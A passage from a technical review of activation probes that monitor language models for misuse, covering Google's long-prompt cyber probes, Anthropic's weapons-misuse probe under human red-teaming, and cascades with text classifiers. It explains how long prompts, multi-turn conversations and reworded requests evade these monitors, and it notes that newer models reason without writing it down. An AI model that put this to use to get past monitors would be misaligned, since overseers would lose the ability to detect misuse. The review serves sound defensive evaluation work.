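The studies also differ in their classifiers and prompt preparation, so training data may not explain all of the improvement. The second probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts on average, but 17% of the emails in one dataset. At a stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 3.7%, it caught 65% of plain harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 97% at a similar rate. On jailbreaks, the probe caught 60% and Llama Guard caught 29%.

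Fomin also tested whether a classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from the activations, and it was correct 89% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe that detects the source dataset can often classify a prompt correctly from that alone.

It is less clear that such shortcuts cause the drop. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. Removing the directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that information about the dataset and information about harm overlap, so it is difficult to remove one and keep the other. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap. Some researchers who study deception instead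 select directions that transfer between datasets.

### Asking the model to classify first

A probe's recall also depends on the position at which it reads the activations. On HarmBench, moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the marker just before the model's reply raised recall from 43% to 65%. On a dataset of prompt injections in emails, the same move lowered recall from 71% to 29%.

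David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short request to classify the message and read the activation at the end of that request. The system then discards the added text, so it doesn't affect the model's reply. They tested on datasets absent from training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The average gain over nine datasets was about 4 points on Llama, 3 on Gemma-4-12B and less than 1 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the AUROC was already close to its ceiling.

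This fits the finding that models recognize harmful prompts almost perfectly when asked. But asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes A and B improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". So the probe was not simply reading the model's judgment of harm, and David and Fomin do not claim that it detects harmfulness itself. The result shows that a probe at the end of a prompt may perform poorly more because of where it reads activations than because of limits on what the model can represent.

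### Comparing a probe with the words alone

A word-count classifier is a quick way to check whether a test can show that a probe detects more than vocabulary. It scores a prompt by adding up a weight for each word, usually counting rare words more heavily. On many datasets, this is enough to classify prompts well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.98 for such classifiers on toxicity and jailbreak data.

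Comparing probes with text classifiers is more useful on unfamiliar data, where vocabulary changes. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe far outperformed word counts on the six test datasets, which is good evidence that it had learned something more general. Tsatsos's results were mixed. On XSTest prompt types absent from training, the probes' AUROCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text classifier. On OR-Bench, the advantage was only 0.03 on one model but 0.20 on another.

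Another check is to replace words with synonyms. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that doing this on 820 prompts lowered AUROC by only 0.7 points, so those probes did not depend on exact wording. But in one of the scenarios, a classifier given only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.995, so length is another shortcut worth checking.

*The Illusion of Intent* found a much larger effect. Removing the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost useful information would score about 0.5. These probes scored the harmful prompt below the harmless one in more than 90% of pairs, so something in the edited texts must have pushed the scores in the wrong direction. The experiment shows that the probes were fragile, but it overstates how much of their signal came from keywords.

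### Training on matched examples

If format and harm always occur together in the training data, the obvious remedy is to add examples that separate them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes it is being tested. With ordinary training data, the probes scored nearly 100% using format alone. The researchers then included both formats in each class, so the probes had to use some other signal.

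*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) provides the clearest results on a safety task. In the standard test, text length and position in the conversation alone predicted injections with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Ordinary probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding such texts to the training data as harmless examples cut that rate to 3–16% across six models. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

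Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests are also a demanding test. In *The Entanglement Wall*, harmful requests could score higher than their harmless partners even though scores overlapped across pairs. If the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair and 2 and 1 in another, the probe ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates harmful from harmless in both.

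Even with matched training data, a probe's results depend on where it is used. Kale and Vishwanath found that in applications absent from training, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied with the model and the method of setting the threshold. The matched training data also improved a text-only filter, so part of the benefit comes from better examples rather than from activations.

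## Google's cyber-misuse probes on very long prompts

Most of the texts in these tests were short, but Google's Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. A standard probe missed nearly every attack in the long prompts. A probe that combined its token scores differently missed only 3%, with few extra false alarms. This change helped less on other kinds of input, and the probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded.

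The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They check what users send but not the model's replies. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask for similar things, and both kinds of request resemble ordinary programming.

### Data for training, setting thresholds and testing

No prompt appeared in more than one of the three stages, and several kinds of input appeared only in the tests.

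| Kind of input | Training | Setting the threshold | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes, none about code | Yes, all about code |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Long prompts containing an attack | No | No | Yes |
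| Published jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Automatically rewritten attacks | No | No | Yes |

The training set was small. Kramár and colleagues list 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks, but they don't give a separate count for the harmless security questions. The ordinary prompts used in training came from a different Google service than those used later.

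Each long prompt is almost entirely code from public software projects, plus one short request. The researchers removed every long attack whose request also appeared in the short training data, which left 436 of 2,147. The test therefore isolates the effect of length fairly well, but it is artificial, because the harmful content in a real long session might be spread over many messages.

To choose a threshold, they minimized a weighted average of the error rates:

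L = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Only ordinary short prompts and short attacks were available at this stage, so the formula reduces to (50 · FPR + 5 · FNR)/55. A threshold with an FPR of 0.5% and an FNR of 10% gives 1.36%. A lower threshold with an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 6% gives 1.45%, so the procedure selects the first, although it misses more attacks. No long prompts were used to choose the threshold, so the experiment simulates an operator who sets a threshold on short traffic and then starts receiving whole codebases.

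### Rules for combining token scores

A probe gives every token j a score sⱼ. Most of these probes pass each token's activation through a small neural network to get a vector yⱼ, then compute sⱼ = v · yⱼ with a learned vector v. The probes differ mainly in how they combine the n token scores into one score S for the prompt.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | S = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n |
| Attention | S = Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) |
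| Maximum (MultiMax) | S = max sⱼ |
| Maximum of rolling means | S = the highest value of Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ over any ten consecutive tokens |

McKenzie and colleagues used the attention rule, with its learned weighting vector q, in their main probe. They also introduced a plain version of the rolling rule, and Kramár and colleagues later added attention weights inside each window. Kramár and colleagues also tested a moving average that Anthropic proposed in 2025. It sets Eⱼ = 0.5 · sⱼ + 0.5 · Eⱼ₋₁ at each token and takes the highest value of E.

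The formulas show a single "head", meaning one v and, where needed, one q. The neural-network probes used ten or twenty heads and added up their results.

### How length hides an attack

Suppose the threshold is 1, a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score +10, and every other token scores −0.1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is

(200 × 10 − 800 × 0.1)/1,000 = 1.92

and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives

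(200 × 10 − 899,800 × 0.1)/900,000 ≈ −0.10

and the probe misses it. The score falls below the threshold once the prompt exceeds about 1,800 tokens.

A new threshold for long prompts wouldn't help much, because the probe still couldn't reliably rank attacks above harmless prompts. In this example, a harmless prompt of the same length scores exactly −0.1, so the attack raises the score by only 0.002. Ordinary differences between codebases would change the score by far more.

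Attention postpones the problem. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the score is 8.3 at 1,000 tokens but −0.06 at 900,000. The reason is easiest to see from the way such a probe can run while the model reads. It keeps the current average A and the total weight so far, Z. A new token with weight a and score s changes the average by

(a/Z) · (s − A)

where Z includes the new token. After hundreds of thousands of tokens Z is enormous, so even a heavily weighted token barely moves the average.

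### How length produces false alarms

Under the maximum rule, harmless tokens can't dilute an attack, because they never lower the highest score. But every additional token is another chance for a harmless prompt to cross the threshold. If each token does so independently with probability p, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the rule flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and about 59% of those with 900,000. An operator who tested only short prompts would see only the low false positive rate. To keep the rate at 0.1% for the long prompts, p would have to be about one in a billion.

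Because real tokens are not independent, the calculation shows the direction of the problem better than its size. High scores cluster in texts that discuss security, and many codebases may contain no high-scoring tokens.

The rolling rule requires a high score over a stretch of text. With equal weights, a window with one stray token at +10 and nine tokens at −0.1 averages 0.91, just below the threshold of 1. The harmful request fills whole windows and scores 10, however long the prompt is. Two stray tokens in the same window would average 1.92 and cause a false alarm, but if stray tokens occurred independently at a rate of one in a million, this would happen in only about 8 of every million long prompts. The actual benefit should be smaller, since one phrase can raise the scores of several neighboring tokens and the learned weights may let a single token determine most of its window's score.

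### Results on long prompts

Both failures showed up clearly in the tests.

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
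| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The mean and attention probes raised almost no false alarms on long prompts because they flagged hardly any long prompts. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long inputs, but their figures show that it raises almost none.

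The two MultiMax probes caught nearly every long attack, but the one with 20 heads also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Extra heads may cause more false alarms, since each head contributes its own maximum and so gives stray tokens another chance to raise the score. The gap between the two probes may also be partly due to chance, because their results varied a lot with the random seed used in training.

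Kramár and colleagues selected the maximum of rolling means for further experiments. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which this design missed 7, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%, far below 99%.

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the threshold data. When they simulated repeating this procedure, the selected design beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time and the linear probes every time, but it beat the other top designs only about half the time. They picked this design after seeing the test results, so its figures probably overstate its performance slightly.

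The rolling rule helps with long prompts but does not improve probes in general. On a set of classification tasks for the open model Gemma-2 9B, where training and test texts came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe scored slightly higher than the rolling one, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979.

### Conversations, jailbreaks and rewritten requests

The selected probe's results on the other shifts were much less even.

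| | Linear probe, mean | Linear probe, moving average | Maximum of rolling means | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63% | 5% | 26% | 14% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 48% | 14% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8% | 75% | 11% | 20% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 11% | 17% | 7% | 14% |

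The moving-average probe caught the most multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Either it had mostly learned to detect the topic, or its threshold was far too low for conversations.

Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the selected probe. This may be partly because Flash flags text more readily, since it also flagged about twice as many harmless security questions. The comparison on harmless conversations is weak, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 61. Still, a language model that reads the text seems better at detecting attacks whose purpose is indirect, while the probe did better on published jailbreaks.

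Length probably explains little of the probe's trouble with multi-turn conversations. Earlier turns can make harmful text look harmless in a model's activations, as researchers found in the work on circuit breakers, and no rule for combining token scores can recover a signal that is weak in every score. But the training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the probe had little chance to learn what they look like. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires varied training data as well as the right architecture, but they did not test how much additional conversations would have helped.

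For the rewritten attacks, another Gemini model reworded each harmful request once, without feedback, although the researchers had tuned the rewriting procedure beforehand. Rewording could have made a request harmless, so a rewrite counted only if an automated judge found the answer it obtained at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A miss rate of 42% against such a limited attacker is poor, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

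Applying the plain maximum rule to the same rolling-window probe lowered the miss rates to 22% for multi-turn attacks and 23% for rewritten ones. The probe then flagged 1.8% of long harmless prompts, slightly more than before, and nearly twice as many short harmless security questions as before. The results also depended much more on the random starting point, so the researchers preferred the steadier version.

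The comparison with Flash also depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted relative to missed attacks. Flash had the lowest weighted error in the study under the original weights. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, the selected probe's threshold rose. It then flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and beat Flash, whose yes-or-no answers don't change with the weights. But the probe now missed 10% of long attacks, 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of rewritten ones. Under the same weights, even the ordinary attention probe scored better than Flash while missing 92% of long attacks, so a good weighted average can hide near-total failure on one kind of input.

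### The cost of training on long prompts

The ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. When Kramár and colleagues trained it this way, its miss rate on long attacks fell from 88% to 1.3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

This training cost 22 times as much. It is difficult because activations for long prompts take up so much memory. If a model's activations at one layer have 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, a 900,000-token prompt takes up 9 gigabytes at that layer. The researchers could not fit all the long activations into their processors' memory, so they built software to move data in and out.

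A probe is so small that a company like Google could easily pay 22 times as much to train one. The cost matters more when researchers want to try many designs, training each from 100 starting points. Google's researchers ran one such search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It evaluated about 2,500 designs and found a maximum rule on its own. Its final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. This result is weaker evidence that short training data is enough, because the search used some long prompts to score the candidates.

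### A later probe trained on long sessions

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI took the more expensive approach of training on long conversations. The probe in their paper, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, reads the activations of the company's model Beam. They trained it on 52,387 conversations, mostly with AI agents that use software tools. The median length was about 18,600 tokens and the maximum about 221,000.

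Alfano and colleagues also labeled their data differently from Google. They had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk, because a single label on a 900,000-token prompt doesn't show which 200 tokens matter. In a direct comparison on finding harmful requests, probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 and probes trained on one label per conversation scored 0.641, on a measure like AUROC but restricted to false positive rates below 10%. For deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, whole-conversation labels were slightly better, at 0.958 against 0.947.

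The probe is a small recurrent network that updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token and raises an alarm if any token's score crosses the threshold. Under this maximum rule, false alarms could become more likely as prompts get longer. Training and the choice of threshold both counter this. Training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk, which in harmless chunks are the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm. The threshold is set using whole conversations, so that no more than 5% of harmless ones trigger an alarm at any point.

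Alfano and colleagues then ran the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, some as long as 1.02 million tokens. It flagged 0.56% of them. An attention probe with the same kind of pooling as Google's flagged 1.62%, but it used different labels and no rolling windows, so this was not a test of Google's selected probe. Three language models used as classifiers flagged fewer than 0.1%, but they judged whole sessions and had their own thresholds.

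The false-alarm rate is low partly because the material was easy. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations generated for the study, 6.9% of those from actual deployment and about 19% of those from one outside supplier, though the last figure is very uncertain. All of these conversations were far shorter than the longest coding sessions, so subject matter can affect false alarms more than length does.

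The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the main test, compared with 88.4% for the attention probe and 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. Every method got worse at detecting harmful chunks as more text preceded them. Only 29 of the conversations used for this analysis had chunks with more than 128,000 tokens before them, so the study provides almost no evidence about catching attacks at the lengths Google tested.

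The probe, which was trained on long sessions, did worse than all three language models at low false positive rates on 1,750 short, isolated requests. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56% with the probe, but the attacker had received no feedback from it.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Probes and language models make different mistakes, and a probe costs over 10,000 times less to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined them in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

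- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt passes.
- If it is at or above τ₂, the system flags the prompt.
- If it is in between, the language model decides.

The best combination of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts Flash had to check as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending Flash more prompts raised the error, which means the probe was right more often than Flash about the prompts the probe scored as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, did worse than Flash in the same role. These results are quite uncertain, though, and most of the differences between combinations are within the margin of error.

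A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold, τ₁. In the earlier example, with τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 3, the short attack scores 1.92 under the mean rule and goes to the language model, but the long one scores −0.10 and gets through without that check. Under the rolling rule, both score 10 and the system flags them immediately. The choice of aggregation rule therefore matters just as much when a language model backs up the probe. The same limit applies to rewritten and multi-turn attacks. Flash is better at catching them, but it only receives those whose probe scores fall between the two thresholds.

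### Use in Gemini

Google has deployed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. They report no error rates from actual use. Google does not seem to have published a separate report on the probes' performance since, and any such figures would most likely appear in the model safety reports listed on Google DeepMind's *frontier safety* page. Figures from real traffic would be especially useful for long prompts, because the study's long prompts were artificial and each contained a single short request.

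## Anthropic's weapons-misuse probes under human red-teaming

Google tested its probes on recorded and automatically rewritten attacks, and the probes checked users' prompts but not the model's replies. Anthropic published a harder test in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a linear probe that reads Claude's activations as the model writes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to break a system built around this probe, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. But it also included a separate text classifier, so these figures are weaker evidence about the probe alone.

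### The text classifiers that came first

Anthropic's earlier defense, Constitutional Classifiers, used two language models that read the text of a conversation, one checking the prompt and the other the response. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests that Claude refused.

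Checking prompts and responses separately has a weakness, because a response's meaning can depend on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues switched to an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers. They then added a smaller classifier to screen traffic first, so only about 10% reached the larger one. Together with other optimizations, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The smaller classifier still had to process all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

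A probe can do that first check with almost no extra computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

### A score at every token

The probe joins the activations from all layers at token t into one long vector xₜ and computes the usual linear score:

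zₜ = w · xₜ + b

The activations at each token of the response also reflect the prompt and everything written so far. The system can stop a response as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

The risk is that one stray token could block a harmless response. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

An isolated high score is then much less likely to raise a flag, as with Google's ten-token windows. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best among the sizes Cunningham and colleagues tried, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through.

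In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window, so the system stores one number and updates it at every token instead of keeping the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the moving average, because the window worked well enough.

### Why an ordinary loss misleads a streaming probe

Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text, but the probe has to score text from the first tokens on, before anything harmful has appeared.

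Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless account of how a disease spreads. One then turns to weapons and is labeled "harmful", while the other continues with public health and is labeled "harmless". Their activations are identical until they diverge, so the probe must give both openings the same score.

The usual loss for such a classifier is cross-entropy, which converts the score into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z̄)). The loss at each token is −log p if the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if it is "harmless". On the shared opening, text A's "harmful" label pushes p up and text B's "harmless" label pushes it down, so the sum of their losses is lowest at p = 0.5. The probe therefore learns to assign a harmless paragraph a 50% probability of harm because harmful text followed it in half of the examples.

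Cunningham and colleagues keep cross-entropy but weight each position by how harmful the probe currently finds it:

L = Σ wₜ · lossₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights add up to 1. A small τ concentrates the loss on the highest-scoring positions, and a very large τ makes the weights nearly equal. They used τ = 1.

Suppose each text has only two positions, an opening and an ending, and the probe scores the endings correctly, at +4 for text A and −4 for text B. The table gives the total loss over both texts for two possible scores on the opening.

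| Score on the shared opening | Probability of harm | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −4 | 2% | 2.04 | 0.04 |

The probe does better by staying undecided when the weights are equal, but with softmax weights it does much better by correctly scoring the opening as harmless. In text A, the ending then scores eight points higher than the opening, so the opening gets a weight of only 0.0003 and its misleading label has little effect.

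The probe can't get a low loss by scoring everything as harmless. If both positions in text A score −4, each gets half the weight and the loss for that text is 4.0.

The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily during training, which suits a system in which a single flag ends the response. For a harmless text with 99 positions that score −4 and one that scores +4, the loss is 3.9 with softmax weights. With equal weights it is only 0.06, so training would barely correct the mistake.

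McKenzie and colleagues also used softmax weights, but they used them to combine token scores into a single score for a finished text. Anthropic applies the weights only to its probe's training loss, and every token keeps its own score.

Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate (ASR), and using both lowered it most. Two other losses, based on the highest score so far, did worse. The simpler of these adjusts the probe only at the highest-scoring token, which can make learning unstable.

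### Recorded attacks from unfamiliar people

For the offline test, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The labels came from a text classifier that graded how harmful each exchange was, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not help.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get weapons-related information. None of these red-teamers' work had been used to train any of the classifiers. Splitting by person is stricter than splitting at random, because one person's attempts often resemble each other and a random split would put some of them in the training set. The subject matter was the same as in training, so this test, like the first tests of circuit breakers, covers new attacks but not new kinds of harm.

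Each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations at its chosen threshold. At these thresholds, the attack success rate with the probe was about 1.4%. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. The full probe beat the smaller of the earlier system's two text classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Several features of the test make the 1.4% ASR lower than it would be against a determined attacker. The inputs were unfamiliar to the probe, but the red-teamers had not aimed them at it and had no feedback from it. An attack also counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even near the end of a response, when the user might already have read most of it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the ASR. They also compared losses, window sizes and layers on this kind of recorded attack,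 which favors the design that scored best.

They also cut every text at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides no evidence about very long conversations. The probe flags a text if its smoothed score crosses the threshold anywhere, so extra length is more likely to cause false alarms than to hide an attack, as Google's results for maximum rules suggest.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat, a dataset of everyday conversations. A threshold set on such conversations is a poor guide to how often the probe will interrupt chemists and biologists, the users most likely to write about dangerous substances for legitimate reasons.

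### Why combining two detectors helped

Cunningham and colleagues then averaged the probe's score with a text classifier's:

z = α · z_probe + (1 − α) · z_classifier

The probe combined with the Haiku-based classifier had the lowest attack success rate of any pair, well below that of either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, although that pair costs more to run.

Averaging helps most when two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each detector scores attacks two units above the threshold on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one unit. Each detector alone misses 2.3% of attacks. The average of the two scores has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so it misses 2.0% of attacks if ρ is 0.9 and 0.7% if ρ is 0.3.

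The measurements fit this explanation. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked the red-teamers' attempts less similarly than the two text classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals that the text classifiers miss, even though all three learned from the same kind of data.

It is less clear that those signals exist only in the protected model's activations. The two text classifiers are the same kind of system in two sizes, so they probably make similar mistakes. The probe differs from both classifiers in its design and in the model it reads. A probe on another model, run over the same text, might have complemented the classifier just as well. Oldfield and colleagues found small differences between original and recomputed activations, which makes this plausible.

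A smaller concern is that Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight α for each pair by minimizing the ASR on the test attacks, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. But for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, equal weights did nearly as well as the tuned ones, so tuning explains little of the improvement.

### The production system

In the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange as Claude writes. If its score crosses a first threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is

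z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the final threshold is 0 and the probe scores an exchange at 3. If the classifier gives −5, the result is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6 and Claude continues. If the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75 and the system stops the response. The first threshold can therefore be loose, since a false alarm from the probe usually leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In Google's cascade, by contrast, the probe could flag the clearest cases without a check by the language model.

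Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Some of the refused exchanges may have been real attempts at misuse, so the false positive rate could be slightly lower.

Four systems went through similar red-teaming. Participants had access to the guarded model and eight questions about weapons, and tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. The table gives compute use relative to the first system.

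| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

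The system with the probe used an eighth as much computation as the two text classifiers in sequence.

The table gives no reason to think that the probe reduced refusals. The exchange classifier and the two text classifiers in sequence both refused less than the system with the probe, though the difference could come from where Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds. Anthropic's announcement cites an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers to 0.05% for the new system. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

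### How much one success in 198,000 attempts proves

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Participants could see whether an attempt had worked and try again, so their inputs were targeted, unlike the recorded attacks. This makes it one of the most demanding published tests of any activation-based defense.

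The lower rate of high-risk attacks could still be luck. If the system had been as vulnerable as the two text classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 such attacks on average, and at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the rate of the oldest system in the table, there would have been at most one about 12% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because these calculations treat attempts as independent, while red-teamers build on their earlier tries. The results are good evidence that the system, which uses much less compute, is not dramatically weaker, but only slight evidence that it is stronger.

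The conditions also changed between tests. The guarded model was first Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Opus 4, then Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. It found that these samples made participants' work more effective. They should therefore have made the later tests harder for the defense, which counts in favor of the system with the probe when it is compared with the oldest one.

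A bounty program can also miss attacks that other people would find. In the program for the two text classifiers in sequence, no attack got answers to all eight questions either, but experts outside the program used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal attacks.

The live test gives fairly strong evidence that few attackers could reliably keep the probe's score low while getting detailed answers. An exchange that stays below the first threshold never reaches the classifier, so anyone who could do this would have beaten the whole system, and almost no one did. But that threshold is far looser than the one in the offline test, catching 5.5% of traffic instead of 0.1% of WildChat, and Claude's own refusal training probably stopped some attempts before either detector mattered. The two tests also used different probes. The offline probe read the activations of Sonnet 4, and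 the live one read those of Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues report no red-teaming of a probe working alone at a threshold strict enough to block users directly.

Anthropic's announcement goes further, claiming that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking its output. That may be true, but neither evaluation tested this separately, because the offline attackers weren't trying to fool the probe and the live attackers faced the probe and the classifier together. Evidence from other models is mixed at best. Earlier turns of a conversation can change the activations behind a harmful answer, and an adapted attack got past another probe every time.

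Anthropic has since used probes against other kinds of misuse. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes with its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, to flag possible cyber misuse in real time, and that it might block traffic it identified as malicious. Anthropic expected this to cause friction for legitimate security researchers.

### Tools that translate activations into text

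A probe for weapons misuse can only detect what its labels describe. Anthropic's interpretability team has been developing a different kind of tool that describes an activation in words.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team now considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says that monitoring activations can already help find problems that reading the text misses, but is not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

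*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into text. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction close to the original. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the second model returns (2.9, 4.2), the distance between them is about 0.22, so the description must have carried most of the information.

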